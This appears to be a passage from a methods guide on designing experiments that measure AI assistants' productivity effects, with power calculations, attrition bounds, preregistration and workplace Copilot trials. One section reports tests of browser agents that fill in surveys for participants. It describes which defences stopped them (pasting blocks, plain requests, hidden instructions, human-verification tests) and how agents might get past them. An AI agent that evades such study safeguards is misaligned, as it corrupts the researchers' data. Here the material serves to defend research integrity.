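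Cruces and colleagues saved each participant's text every minute and identified 6% of the control group as AI users from emojis, bullet points or scraps of a chatbot conversation. They suspected another 7%, who had left the page and whose text had suddenly grown by as much as it did for people in the AI group who used the assistant. The AI group is a good benchmark because the experimenter knows for certain who in that group used AI.

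Researchers can also use the known users in the AI group to estimate how many cheats a rule misses. If the rule catches only 80% of them, 13% suspected in the control group implies that about 16% actually used AI. This estimate is probably still too low, because people in the AI group have no reason to hide their use, so the rule catches them more easily.

Counting how often participants switch windows is a weaker way to detect AI use. When Xu and Malkin flagged frequent switchers, the results matched their main rule for 80% of participants, but they included many people the rule had not flagged and missed many it had. Completion time is unreliable too. Suspected AI users took a median of about 10 minutes on the survey, compared with about 6 for everyone else, but that difference could be due to chance.

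Logging and blocking are not the only options, and the right choice depends on where people work.

| Method | What it prevents or reveals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant built into the task page | Fixes the model and records every request from the AI group | Doesn't stop the control group from using AI elsewhere |
| Logging without blocking | Reveals most pasted text and keeps normal editing | Misses other devices and retyped text |
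| Supervised session | Stops phones and extra windows | Expensive, and people may work differently when someone is watching |
| Managed computers | Lets the experimenter switch off AI tools | Needs an employer's or laboratory's equipment |

For short online tasks, it works well to build the assistant into the task page and log pasted text. The AI group then has little reason to leave the page, and the logs show how many people in the control group pasted text from elsewhere. The consent form has to disclose the logging, which may itself discourage some cheating.

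A supervised session is the most reliable way to keep the control group from using AI. Lehmann and colleagues used laboratory software and supervisors to keep students off their phones and out of other browser windows. They also blocked the clipboard by accident, which shows why the experimenter should first do every task on the machines participants will use, once as a member of each group. Xu and Malkin suggest that recruitment platforms could offer locked-down browsers like those some universities use for exams, and they treat screen recording as a last resort.

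### Why excluding suspected cheaters can bias the result

Removing control participants whose logs suggest they used AI partly undoes the random assignment that made the groups comparable. Velutharambath and colleagues found that 57% of the researchers who had noticed AI use in their crowdsourced data excluded the suspect answers. Such exclusions can be reasonable in an opinion survey.

In Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment, younger workers and frequent AI users were more likely to use AI against the rules. Removing rule-breakers from the control group makes the two groups less comparable, because similar people remain in the AI group, where AI use is allowed and nobody can tell who would have cheated.

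In the invented office from earlier sections, the keen half of the workers take 20 minutes without the assistant and 15 with it, and the other half take 30 minutes either way. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 20 of the 50 keen users in the control group secretly use AI.

| | AI group | Control group | Effect of assignment | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cheats | 22.5 minutes | 25 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
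| 20 people cheat and everyone stays in | 22.5 minutes | 24 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 20 people cheat and the experimenter drops them | 22.5 minutes | 26.25 minutes | 3.75 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

Keeping everyone in the analysis understates the effect of assignment, but dividing that estimate by the 30-point gap in AI use between the groups gives the correct effect of using AI, 5 minutes. Dropping the control participants who used AI overstates both effects by half, because they were fast workers even without it. If they had been slow workers, dropping them would have understated both effects.

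Wrongly excluding people for suspected AI use adds to the bias. Among the researchers who had noticed AI use, 64% told Velutharambath and colleagues that unusually fast completion was one of the signs. Removing the fastest people from the control group makes the group with the assistant look faster by comparison, whether or not any of those removed had used AI. Jo and Raghavan removed people who wrote with unusually few pauses and corrections, which would also exclude a fluent writer who had planned the text before typing.

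Automatic expulsion causes the same problem. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), a study of how people prepare for a negotiation, ended the session of anyone who tried three times to capture the screen during the preparation phase, and dropped their data. If people without AI have more reason to capture the screen, a rule like this removes more of them.

The main analysis should therefore keep all participants in their randomly assigned groups, as the Ghent University plan, *The impact of generative AI on productivity in knowledge work*, does. The experimenter can then estimate the effect of AI use twice, once with the lowest plausible level of contamination and once with the highest. The experimenter can still fairly exclude people whose logs show outside AI use on the baseline task, because that use occurs before the groups are treated differently. The result then describes people who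 follow instructions, and the write-up should report how many participants were excluded.

### AI inside the browser and agents that do the whole study

Activity logs and blocks on copy and paste were designed for people who open a chatbot in another window and paste the answer back. Some browsers and browser extensions now put an assistant on the same page, and office programs offer to draft or rewrite text inside the document. A participant can use these without leaving the page, and may not think of a "polish this" button as AI.

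Such tools may leave no record of typing or pasting. In Xu and Malkin's tests, the text that one AI agent entered registered as neither. Regular snapshots would still show that the text had grown, and growth with no recorded typing or pasting is a good reason to look closer.

On managed computers, an administrator may be able to turn off the AI features for the control group. The administrator should check that this doesn't also turn off ordinary spelling correction, which would handicap the control group just as blocking the clipboard does. Software updates can turn AI features back on, so someone should check an account from each group on the day of the session. At the end, researchers should list the specific AI features and ask participants which ones they used.

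Agents that operate a browser by themselves raise a larger problem, because they can read the instructions, do the task and answer the questionnaire. The time on the page and the grade then reflect the agent's speed and writing. An agent could also do the baseline task, so comparing each person's first and second results would not reveal it.

In February 2026 Xu and Malkin tested three such agents on their drone survey, running each one 30 times on each of three versions.

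| Version of the survey | Claude | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 17 of 30 completed | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Copy and paste disabled | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Request for answers without AI | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

Disabling copy and paste stopped Perplexity's agent, which entered text by pasting, but made no difference to Claude's. Asking for answers without AI stopped Claude's agent and reduced Perplexity's completions by two thirds. A plain request may therefore work better on agents than on the people who launch them. These results may not last, because agents have improved a great deal since February. Participants could also give their agents more persuasive instructions than the short ones Xu and Malkin tried.

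Rilla and colleagues describe other defences, such as tests to verify that a visitor is human and hidden instructions that only software can see. They note that an agent can hand control back to its owner when it meets such a test, and that better agents may recognize the hidden instructions and ignore them. If agents become common on a recruitment platform, a supervised session will be the only reliable way to know that a person did the work.

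For now, it is still worth asking participants at the end whether they used AI, with a promise that the answer won't affect their pay. In Xu and Malkin's tests, the agents that finished the survey reported being AI in 61 of 63 cases.

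## Sample size, drop-out and the analysis plan

Cheating in the control group shrinks the effect an experiment can find, so the experimenter has to recruit more people to detect it. The experimenter should settle the sample size, the rules for drop-outs and the method of analysis before anyone starts work, because once the results are in, it is tempting to choose whatever makes them look clearest.

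*The impact of generative AI on productivity in knowledge work*, a trial at Ghent University, has a public plan detailed enough to follow the reasoning, which Lippens and Van der Linden registered in June 2026. They aim to recruit 307 adults at the start of their careers, such as job seekers and students close to graduation, who all do the same four tasks in an online survey. The AI group has ChatGPT on the survey page, running OpenAI's o4-mini model, and the control group may not use AI or any other outside tool. Each person has a 55% chance of being assigned to the control group, which should put about 169 people there and 138 in the AI group. The main outcome is an index that averages speed and quality over the four tasks.

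The trial was due to end on September 21, 2026. In early October the registry still listed it as in development, and no results seem to have appeared since.

### The smallest effect a trial can find

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would probably find. By convention, "probably" means 80% of the time, and "find" means getting a result that is statistically significant at the 5% level. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research network known for randomized trials of anti-poverty programs, explains the formula. For two groups of $n_T$ and $n_C$ people, with the effect in SDs, it is

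$$\text{MDE} = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_T} + \frac{1}{n_C}}.$$

With 138 and 169 people, the square root is 0.115, and 2.8 times that is about 0.32 SD.

The square root is the standard error of the difference between the groups. An estimate counts as significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly at that threshold, half of all estimates would fall short of it by chance. If the true effect were another 0.84 standard errors from zero, 80% of estimates would exceed the threshold.

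If the assistant raises the index by only 0.2 SD, the Ghent trial has about a 41% chance of a significant result. An estimate must be at least 0.22 SD to be significant, so any significant result would overstate the effect.

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. These totals assume two equal groups.

| True effect | People needed | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 SD | 56 | Noy and Zhang's time saving |
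| 0.45 SD | 155 | Noy and Zhang's gain in grades |
| 0.32 SD | 306 | The Ghent plan |
| 0.20 SD | 784 | |
| 0.10 SD | 3,136 | |

Experimenters often base their sample size on the effect that an earlier study found, but J-PAL warns that published studies typically give an optimistic figure. *Sample Size and Power Calculations*, from the research organization Innovations for Poverty Action, recommends starting from the smallest effect that would matter for the decision.

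For an office experiment, that means starting from the minutes saved. Noy and Zhang's control group took 27 minutes, with an SD of about 15, so an effect of 0.32 SD would be 4.8 minutes, or 18%. A firm that would buy the assistant for a 10% time saving needs to detect a difference of 2.7 minutes, or 0.18 SD, which takes about 970 people. If a study of 307 people found no significant effect, that would not be enough reason for the firm to reject the assistant.

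### Why the control group is larger

An equal split gives the most precise estimate for a given total sample size, but a modest imbalance reduces precision by almost nothing. Two groups of about 153 would have a minimum detectable effect of 0.320 SD, compared with 0.321 SD for groups of 138 and 169.

Lippens and Van der Linden made the control group larger because they expect some of its members to use AI anyway. They will look for signs of AI use in the behavior logs. If they had to exclude 31 people, or 18% of the control group, each group would have 138 members and the minimum detectable effect would be 0.34 SD.

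The main analysis will keep suspected cheaters in their randomly assigned groups. The researchers will report results without them only as a secondary check, because dropping people after random assignment makes the groups less comparable.

This choice is right, but it means the 31 extra people mostly protect the secondary analysis. Cheating hurts the main analysis by diluting the effect, and J-PAL accounts for that by dividing the minimum detectable effect by the difference in usage rates between the groups. Suppose 80% of the AI group use the assistant, as in Noy and Zhang's experiment, and 18% of the control group cheat. The smallest effect of use that the trial could reliably detect is then 0.32/0.62, or 0.52 SD, compared with 0.40 SD if nobody cheated. Getting back to 0.40 SD would take more than 500 participants instead of 307, so preventing the cheating would reduce the number of people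 needed by about 200.

### Four tasks from one person

The Ghent participants will produce 1,228 pieces of work, but these will not be independent observations. Someone who writes slowly is likely to be slow on all four tasks, so their fourth result partly repeats the first three.

The design effect for teams, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, also applies here, with $m$ as the number of tasks per person and $\rho$ as the correlation between one person's results on different tasks. In Noy and Zhang's control group, the correlation between grades was 0.41. With four tasks, this gives a design effect of 2.23, so the 1,228 results carry about as much information as 551 independent ones. An analyst who ignored this would calculate a standard error a third too small and, if the assistant had no effect, would still find a significant one about 19% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

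Lippens and Van der Linden avoid the problem by averaging each person's four scores and analyzing one number per person. Extra tasks still help because averaging reduces the noise in the scores. For this reason, McKenzie (2012), in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, recommends taking several measurements close together for noisy outcomes. The table uses the Ghent group sizes and a correlation of 0.41, and gives the effect in standard deviations of a single task's score.

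| Tasks per person | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 SD |
| 2 | 0.27 SD |
| 4 | 0.24 SD |
| 8 | 0.22 SD |

The gain from adding tasks shrinks quickly because extra tasks do not reduce the differences between people. Even with unlimited tasks, the figure would not fall below 0.21 SD. A second or third task usually costs less than another participant, but the main reason to add an eighth is to cover another part of the job.

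The table also helps interpret the Ghent figure of 0.32, which is in SDs of the index. An average of several scores varies less from person to person than any single score, so if the tasks correlate at 0.41, 0.32 SD on the index corresponds to about 0.24 SD on each task. The Ghent trial is therefore somewhat more sensitive than a direct comparison with Noy and Zhang's results would suggest. Lippens and Van der Linden also caution that the two scales differ.

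### What a baseline task saves

A baseline task can reduce the number of people needed because it explains part of the differences in their results. IPA considers a baseline measure of the main outcome the most effective way to reduce unexplained variance, and expects only marginal gains from adding other traits.

When the baseline and the outcome have a correlation of 0.41, adjusting for the baseline in a regression cuts the variance by 17%. The required sample shrinks in proportion, from 307 people to 255. The reduction is larger with a more reliable baseline. In their working paper, Noy and Zhang averaged each person's grades over the graders and found a correlation of 0.49, which removes 24% of the variance.

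Both figures come from the control group and are too high for the experiment as a whole, because the correlation in the AI group was only 0.14. If grades are equally spread in the two groups, a regression with one common slope removes about 8% of the variance, which reduces the required sample by 23 people instead of 52.

A second main task improves precision more than a baseline task of the same length whenever the correlation between tasks is below 0.5. Using the extra half hour for a second main task would lower the minimum detectable effect from 0.32 to 0.27 SD, while a baseline would lower it only to 0.29. The baseline doubles the length of the session but reduces the number of participants needed by at most a sixth.

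The better reasons to include a baseline are that it gives a fair basis for exclusions, shows whether the groups started equal, and shows what kind of people dropped out. It can also improve the random assignment. Huang, Long and Pi (*The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity*, 2025) plan to sort more than 400 students by their scores on writing and literature-search tests and then randomize within each level. This keeps chance from putting most of the strong writers in one group. A short baseline, such as one email before a session of five, provides most of these benefits.

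How the analysis uses the baseline can change whether an effect is significant. A post on the World Bank's blog describes a trial in Malawian childcare centers, where classroom scores before and after the program correlated at only 0.19. Subtracting the first score from the second gave an effect of 0.45 SD, which was not significant. Including the first score in a regression gave 0.58 SD, which was significant at the 1% level. The program's centers had started 0.15 SD ahead, and subtraction removed all of that head start, although at such a low correlation only about a fifth of it would have lasted. The regression is the better method here, but an experimenter who tries both after seeing the data gets two chances at a significant result. The analysis plan should therefore specify the regression in advance.

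### One main outcome

Testing time and quality separately on each of the Ghent trial's four tasks would take eight tests. If the assistant had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one would come out significant by chance about 34% of the time. Lippens and Van der Linden therefore name the index as the only outcome that can confirm their hypothesis. They will treat the results for single tasks, for time and for quality as secondary, and either correct them for the number of tests or label them exploratory. Any other weighting of time and quality will also be exploratory. Because gains in speed can cancel out losses in quality in the index, readers will need the secondary results too.

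The result of the Gap experiment depended heavily on the choice of outcome. Farach and colleagues compared two kinds of AI training. Their planned analysis of average scores gave a p-value of 0.223, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 22% of the time. Comparing the shares of people with full marks instead gave a p-value of 0.022.

| Outcome | p-value |
|---|---|
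| Average score (planned) | 0.223 |
| Share scoring the full 20 | 0.022 |
| Share scoring 18 or more | 0.049 |
| Share scoring 17 or more | 0.131 |

Farach and colleagues had a sensible reason for the switch, since most documents had full marks, and they call the result exploratory. But they found that reason after seeing the data, and if the first cut-off had failed, another might have seemed equally sensible. A pilot would have shown that most documents got full marks, and they could then have changed the task or specified the cut-off before the real experiment.

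### When people hand in nothing

Attrition biases the comparison if different kinds of people leave each group. Lippens and Van der Linden plan to analyze everyone who completes the study, and they classify failure to complete the survey as a reason for exclusion unrelated to treatment. That assumption is probably unsafe, because the control group has to do all four tasks by hand and more of its members may give up. They will also keep recruiting until they have enough valid completed sessions, which restores the sample size but does not correct any imbalance between the groups.

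Noy and Zhang lost 6% of the control group and 11% of the AI group. They go too far in arguing that comparing each person with their own first task should eliminate any influence of selective drop-out. The comparison removes differences in starting skill, but some people may have left because they could not get ChatGPT to work for them, and that can't be detected from a first task done without it.

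The gap in drop-out is small enough to limit the harm, however. A common check, from the economist David Lee, is to trim the group that kept more people until both groups have kept equal shares. Here that means removing about 5% of the control group, first from the top of its results and then, in a separate calculation, from the bottom. If the results follow a bell curve, trimming 5% from one end moves the average by about 0.11 SD. The time saving of 0.75 SD would then lie between roughly 0.64 and 0.86 SD, so drop-out could not account for it. Noy and Zhang ran this check on their own data and also found their results robust.

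Drop-out was a much bigger problem at Gap, where half of the 194 pairs used Copilot as they liked (the free pairs). The other 97 (the protocol pairs) had to meet on a video call, talk their plan through and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript. Four of the free pairs (4%) handed in nothing, compared with 26 of the protocol pairs (27%). Of the 165 people assigned to the protocol who answered questions about whether they had followed it, only 37 worked as instructed. Another 77 could not meet their partner, and 51 met but used Copilot separately.

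The protocol pairs scored 5.0 points lower on average, but this compares only the pairs that handed in a plan, 93 free and 71 protocol. The two groups differ because the 71 protocol pairs completed a demanding procedure and the 93 free pairs include some that would have failed at it.

Lee's method assumes that the protocol stopped some pairs from handing in a plan but never caused a pair to hand one in. On that assumption, about 71 of the 93 free pairs would have finished under either arrangement, and about 22 (23.7%) would have failed under the protocol. Nobody can tell which pairs those 22 are, so Farach and colleagues calculated the two extremes.

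| Free pairs removed | Average of the remaining free pairs | Difference from the protocol pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | −5.0 |
| The 22 with the highest scores | 14.0 | −3.3 |
| The 22 with the lowest scores | 17.7 | −7.0 |

The difference lies between −7.0 and −3.3 whichever 22 pairs are the right ones, and between −8.7 and −1.6 after allowing for chance. So drop-out alone can't explain why the protocol pairs did worse.

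This range describes only pairs that would have handed in a plan either way. A manager would also care about the plans that were never handed in. Counting each missing plan as zero points gives averages of 15.0 and 7.8, a difference of −7.2. The range describes the effect on the quality of finished work and the −7.2 describes the effect on what the company received, so a report should give both, along with the share of people who finished.

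When drop-out is heavy, the bounds can become too wide to be useful. In an experiment by Farach and colleagues, the individual task was the last exercise of a full-day event, and only 123 of 194 people in one arm and 87 of 194 in the other handed it in. To calculate the bounds, the researchers had to trim 29% of the submissions from the arm that had more. They estimated that the training raised the share of people with full marks by 15 percentage points, but the bounds ran from −10 to +31.

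The method's assumption is also less plausible when only one group has an assistant. Some people leave the control group because they dislike working without AI, as METR's developers did when they left no-AI tasks unfinished. Others leave the AI group because they cannot sign up for the assistant; 8% of Noy and Zhang's AI group could not register for ChatGPT. If both happen, the drop-out rates can be equal although the groups have lost different people, in which case Lee's method would trim nobody and the problem would go unnoticed.

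Preventing drop-out is therefore better than correcting for it. Building the assistant into the task page removes the sign-up step, and saving drafts automatically leaves something to grade when a participant runs out of time. Paying part of the fee at the end gives both groups a reason to stay. The experimenter should also put the most important task first.

### When one group works in the morning and the other in the afternoon

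All the free pairs at Gap worked in the morning and all the protocol pairs worked in the afternoon, so anything that went wrong in the afternoon looks like an effect of the protocol.

Farach and colleagues argue on three grounds that the time of day did not cause the difference. First, subtracting the largest time-of-day effect in the psychology literature, which is 1.8 points here, still leaves a difference of −3.1. Second, the afternoon group did better than the morning group on the individual task, which an afternoon slump can't explain. Third, afternoon scores varied with how closely pairs followed the protocol.

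The third argument can just as well support the opposite conclusion. In the same analysis, pairs who met and used Copilot together as instructed averaged 12.5 points, pairs who could not meet averaged 12.3, and the morning pairs averaged 17.2. If the protocol lowered scores, it is odd that pairs who never carried it out scored just as low. Time wasted trying to connect could explain this, but so could some other problem that afternoon. The second argument relies on the share of people with full marks, the outcome that Farach and colleagues chose afterwards and on which drop-out could have reversed the result.

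The first argument is the strongest, but it treats tiredness separately from drop-out. Removing another 1.8 points for tiredness from the most cautious trimmed estimate, −3.3, leaves −1.5, which is compatible with no effect once chance error is considered. This estimate also doesn't correct for the model grader's bias toward longer documents, which favored the free pairs. The protocol may well have hurt, but the evidence is much weaker than a 5-point difference on a 22-point scale suggests.

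Running both conditions in every session is easy to arrange at the design stage. The two groups can use separate rooms or video calls, with instructors who swap groups halfway through. If a session can hold only one condition, the experimenter needs many sessions and should randomize which condition each one gets. The analysis then has to treat sessions as clusters, and one session per arm is too few to separate the assistant's effect from differences between sessions. The Ghent trial avoids this problem because its software assigns each person to a condition on arrival, so both groups fill up at the same time.

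### What to write down before starting

A preregistration is a dated public record of the hypotheses, measures and analysis, published before the experimenter collects the data. The experimenter can still change the plan, but readers can see which decisions came before the results and which came after. Farach and colleagues did not preregister their experiment, but they published a list of their decisions, marking five as made in advance and six as made afterwards. This is more disclosure than most papers provide, though readers have to trust the researchers that the first five were made in advance.

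Vague entries in a preregistration weaken it. The registered plan for *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, an experiment that gives professionals different AI models, lists 200 participants in one entry and 250 in another. An experimenter could stop at either number and claim to have followed the plan. Checking the results at 200 and continuing only if they are not significant raises the risk of a false positive.

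Noy and Zhang preregistered their experiment and posted their data and code, but several details, including some figures, changed between the March 2023 working paper and the later manuscript. In the working paper, they defined productivity as earnings per minute but reported time and grades. In the later version, they named time and grades as their two measures.

| | Working paper, 444 people | Later manuscript, 453 people |
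|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 10 minutes, 0.83 SD | 11 minutes, 0.75 SD |
| Gain in grades, in the chart | 0.45 SD | 0.41 SD |
| Gain in grades, in the text | 0.45 SD | 0.45 SD |
| AI group members who said they submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited | 68% | 33% |

The text of the later manuscript probably kept the old 0.45 by mistake when the chart changed. The last row matters more, because someone who read only the working paper would believe that two thirds of the AI group handed in raw ChatGPT output. Nine extra participants can't halve a percentage, so Noy and Zhang must have changed how they counted the answers. None of this threatens the main finding, since the effects on time and grades are large in both versions. But it shows that a plan has to define the minor variables too, including which answers to which question count as "unedited."

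For an experiment on office emails, the essential commitments fit on a page:

- **Sample:** the number of people to assign to each group, and a rule for when recruitment stops.
- **Main outcome:** for example, minutes on the task page, averaged over five emails, with serious errors as a separate outcome.
- **Analysis:** the regression, including how it uses the baseline task, with everyone in the group that chance gave them.
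- **Exclusions:** only reasons that arise before assignment, with all others in a secondary analysis.
- **Missing work:** what happens to people who finish three emails out of five, and which check follows if the drop-out rates differ.
- **Grading:** who grades, the rubric, and what makes an email unacceptable.

The plan should also specify the assistant's exact model and version, and what the experimenter will do if the provider withdraws that model during the experiment.

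The best way to test the analysis plan is to run it on simulated data. J-PAL describes how to estimate a study's statistical power this way. The experimenter generates a dataset with a known effect, runs the planned analysis on it, repeats this at least a thousand times and counts how often the result is significant. Adding simulated cheaters and drop-outs shows how much they would affect the results. Writing the code also exposes gaps that are easy to miss in prose, such as whether the SD for the index comes from the control group or from all participants. These are much easier to settle before the real data come in.

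## Running the experiment inside a workplace

An online experiment can measure how long people take to write an email, but not whether they remember to use the assistant on a busy day or what they do with the time they save. To find out, an employer gives licences to a randomly chosen part of its staff, lets everyone do their normal work, and compares staff with and without licences for months using records from the software they work in.

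### The Microsoft 365 Copilot experiment

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, report a large six-month workplace trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Outlook, Word and Teams. When Copilot was new, a firm could buy at most 300 licences. Microsoft's marketing team recruited firms that agreed to assign at least 50 of their licences at random, and each firm identified at least two workers for each of these licences. Half of those workers got Copilot and the rest worked as before. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms and 7,137 workers took part. The first report on the trial, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), covered 56 firms and just over 6,000 workers.

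Three of the four researchers in the study by Dillon and colleagues worked for Microsoft, and the fourth worked for Harvard Business School. They disclose that Microsoft reviewed the paper for privacy but left the results to them. Some results are unfavorable to Copilot, which is mildly reassuring.

Each firm chose its own volunteers, and the two reports disagree about who they were. The first says most firms kept their highest-priority workers out because participants had only a 50% chance of getting a licence. The later paper suggests that firms may have picked workers they expected to be enthusiastic. The comparison is fair either way, but it's hard to say which workers the results apply to.

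Microsoft's software recorded when a worker opened an email, joined a meeting or edited a document, but the researchers never saw the content, so they could not measure quality. The records start at least four months before the licences arrived, and this period serves the same purpose as a baseline task. During it, the two groups spent almost the same time on email, 11.7 and 11.6 hours a week.

More than 90% of the AI group tried Copilot, but the average member used it in only 41% of the weeks. Weekly use peaked at 55% at the start and settled at around 37%. Average use ranged from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and people's employer explained more than twice as much of the variation in use as how they had worked beforehand. Dillon and colleagues suspect that firms differed in training or management, which they could not observe.

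| Measure | Average before | Effect of assignment | Could be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email time per week | 11.65 hours | −1.29 hours | No |
| Email threads replied to per week | 13.6 | −0.1 | Yes |
| Teams meetings per week | 5.2 hours | +0.08 hours | Yes |
| Documents finished per week | 0.76 | +0.03 | Yes |
| Time to finish a document | 7.8 days | −0.2 days | Yes |
| Time to finish a document with several authors | 12.0 days | −1.7 days | No |

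Time spent on email fell by 11%, and people answered about as many threads as before, so they weren't ignoring their mail. Meeting time showed no statistically significant change. The 95% interval runs from half a minute less to ten minutes more per week, which rules out any useful saving, even though people used Copilot most in Teams. Dillon and colleagues think the results differ because workers can change how they handle email on their own, but have to agree on shorter meetings with colleagues.

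The saving on shared documents is more doubtful. Before the trial, the AI group took 12.5 days on such documents and the control group took 11.5. If that gap was chance, most of it would have closed without Copilot, but an analysis based on changes from each person's starting level would count the narrowing as an effect of Copilot. Perhaps half of the 1.7-day saving could have arisen this way.

### What a log counts as an hour of email

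The first report on the trial put the email saving at 12 minutes a week. The later paper puts it at 77 minutes (1.29 hours). Much of the difference comes from how they define email time.

The first report counted the minutes people spent reading emails, which came to 2.8 hours a week. The later paper measures time in sessions, which continue as long as the person opens another email within 15 minutes. Someone who opens one email every ten minutes from 9:00 to 9:50 has a session of at least 50 minutes, even if each email takes a minute to read. Reading the same six emails in one sitting takes six minutes. If Copilot's summaries lead that person to do this, the log shows at least 44 minutes saved, although the person was probably already spending some of that time on other work.

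The session measure has some merit because it also includes time spent writing replies, and because frequent interruptions slow people down. The true saving in working time probably lies between the two figures. Neither would include time that people spend asking Copilot about their inbox in its separate chat window, unless they also open emails at the same time.

Dillon and colleagues report that the AI group gained 1.44 hours a week of "concentration time", meaning blocks of at least half an hour in the working day without Outlook activity. This measure rises almost automatically when email sessions shrink or merge, so the gain doesn't show that anyone was concentrating.

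Activity logs record what people did in a program, not what they produced. More edits to a document can mean a better document or an AI draft that needed a lot of repair. If the employer already counts finished work, such as resolved complaints or processed invoices, that count is a better main outcome. The first Copilot report cites a trial in which customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour. For jobs without such a count, the experimenter can ask permission to draw a random sample of real emails and reports from both groups and have people grade them.

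### Licences that nobody uses

Low take-up is normal. According to MIT Sloan, adoption averaged only about 60% after a year in the company experiments with software developers that Cui and colleagues pooled. The effect of being assigned an assistant already includes people who don't use it, but the effect of using one depends on what counts as use.

Dillon and colleagues counted people as regular users if they used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, and estimated that it saved those users 3.56 hours a week, or 31% of their email time. They divided the 1.29 hours by the difference in regular use between the groups, about 36 percentage points. This is correct only if people who used Copilot less often saved no time. Most of the AI group used it at least sometimes, so any time the occasional users saved is attributed to the regular users. If any use counted, the estimate would be about 1.4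 hours a week.

A revised version of the paper uses a more inclusive definition. According to Collab365 Spaces' summary, *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week on email*, 80% of the AI group used Copilot in the second half of the trial, and it saved them about two hours a week on email, or 17%. The effect of assignment to the AI group was 1.4 hours. An employer who read only the 31% figure would expect too much.

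Company dashboards define usage in their own ways. According to *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot dashboard counts someone as active after one intentional action in 28 days, and as "habitual" only if they used it in at least nine of the past twelve weeks. The experimenter should choose the threshold for counting someone as a user before seeing the data, and report the effect of being assigned the assistant first.

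### When the employer sets a usage target

An employer with unused licences may order people to use them. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a medical-device company in China that did this. In March 2025 the company gave about 5,000 employees an assistant that could search its technical documents and customer records. A month later only 14.8% had tried it, so the company required 200 queries a month and threatened to fine those who repeatedly fell short about 2% of their monthly pay. By the end of June, 59.1% had tried it.

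Among people who used the assistant in a given month, 12% stopped at exactly 200 queries and 95% made no more than 220. Queries were concentrated in the last days of the month. Gong and colleagues had access to the text of the queries and found that 31% were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

In July the company cut the target to 100. Local HR teams passed this on at different times, and 15 of the 42 branches in the study kept enforcing the old target until the end of the year. Gong and colleagues compared branches that had switched with those that had not, and found that the lower target reduced usage by 29 queries per person per month, or 30%. Of those 29 queries, 26 were repeats or off-task. A manager watching total queries on a dashboard would have seen a large drop in AI use, even though useful use had hardly changed.

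Monthly sales per salesperson also rose by 7% after the switch. It is harder to believe that saved time caused this increase, because 29 queries a month at two minutes each take only about an hour, less than 1% of working time. Gong and colleagues suggest that the end-of-month rush to fill the quota may have been displacing sales calls at a bad time. But the sales data cover only eight branches, the interval runs from about 1% to 14%, and the timing of the switch was not randomized.

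A usage target enforced by a fine would spoil an experiment's estimate of the time saved by using an AI assistant. Suppose assignment to the AI group saves an average of one hour a week and 80% of the group meet the target, but half of those do so only to avoid the fine and save no time. Dividing one hour by 80% gives an estimated saving of 1.25 hours per user, but the 40% who really use the assistant save an average of 2.5 hours.

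### When colleagues share the assistant or its effects

In an office, an employee without a licence can contaminate the control group by asking a colleague who has one to summarize a report. Use of the tools also spreads between colleagues. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that social exposure was the factor most strongly associated with engineers trying coding agents during Microsoft's internal rollout in early 2026.

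An experiment can also overstate the assistant's benefit if licence holders create extra work for their colleagues. For example, in a hypothetical department where everyone spends 10 hours a week on email, the assistant saves each licence holder an hour but makes their messages longer. If half the department has licences, everyone spends an extra 0.3 hours reading the longer messages. Licence holders then spend 9.3 hours on email and the others 10.3, so the measured saving is one hour. If the whole department has licences, the extra reading doubles to 0.6 hours, and each person saves only 0.4 hours.

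Dillon and colleagues looked for effects of this sort by splitting their sample by how many close coworkers had Copilot. They found no clear difference, but the test could easily have missed an effect, because even in the half with more Copilot users nearby, only 37% of close coworkers had it on average, and who worked with whom was not random.

The solution is to randomize whole teams or offices and recruit enough extra people to make up for the design effect. The table shows how many people are needed to detect an effect of 0.2 SD, about the size of Copilot's effect on email time. The intracluster correlation for teams comes from the Gap experiment, and the one for offices is an assumption.

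| What chance assigns | Correlation within the unit | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | | 784 |
| Teams of 10 | 0.14 | 1,772 (178 teams) |
| Offices of 100 | 0.05 | 4,665 (47 offices) |

Logs from before the experiment reduce these numbers, because they make it possible to adjust for lasting differences between teams. An employer with three offices still can't run this experiment, however many people work in each.

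The experimenter can measure colleagues' influence on one another by varying the share of each team that gets licences. A random third of teams get no licences, a third get licences for half their members, and a third get them for everyone. Comparing people without licences in the half-covered teams with people in the teams that have none shows how colleagues' licences affect those without one.

### Staggered rollout

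Random allocation was easy in 2023 because AI assistants were scarce, but they no longer are. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of the Fortune 500 have Microsoft 365 Copilot, and staff will ask why they can't have an assistant when another office does. A staggered rollout gives everybody the assistant eventually and randomizes only the order, which managers accept more readily. They still have to keep the order random, even though most would rather start with the most enthusiastic office.

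Suppose 40 offices start using the assistant in four waves of ten, one at the beginning of each quarter. The experiment compares 10 offices that have the assistant with 30 that don't in the first quarter, 20 with 20 in the second, and 30 with 10 in the third. By the fourth quarter every office has it, so there is no comparison group, and the experiment can't measure the effect of more than nine months' use. If each quarter counted as separate evidence, this design would provide 62.5% as much information as giving the assistant to 20 offices and withholding it from the other 20 all year, so it would need 64 offices to match.

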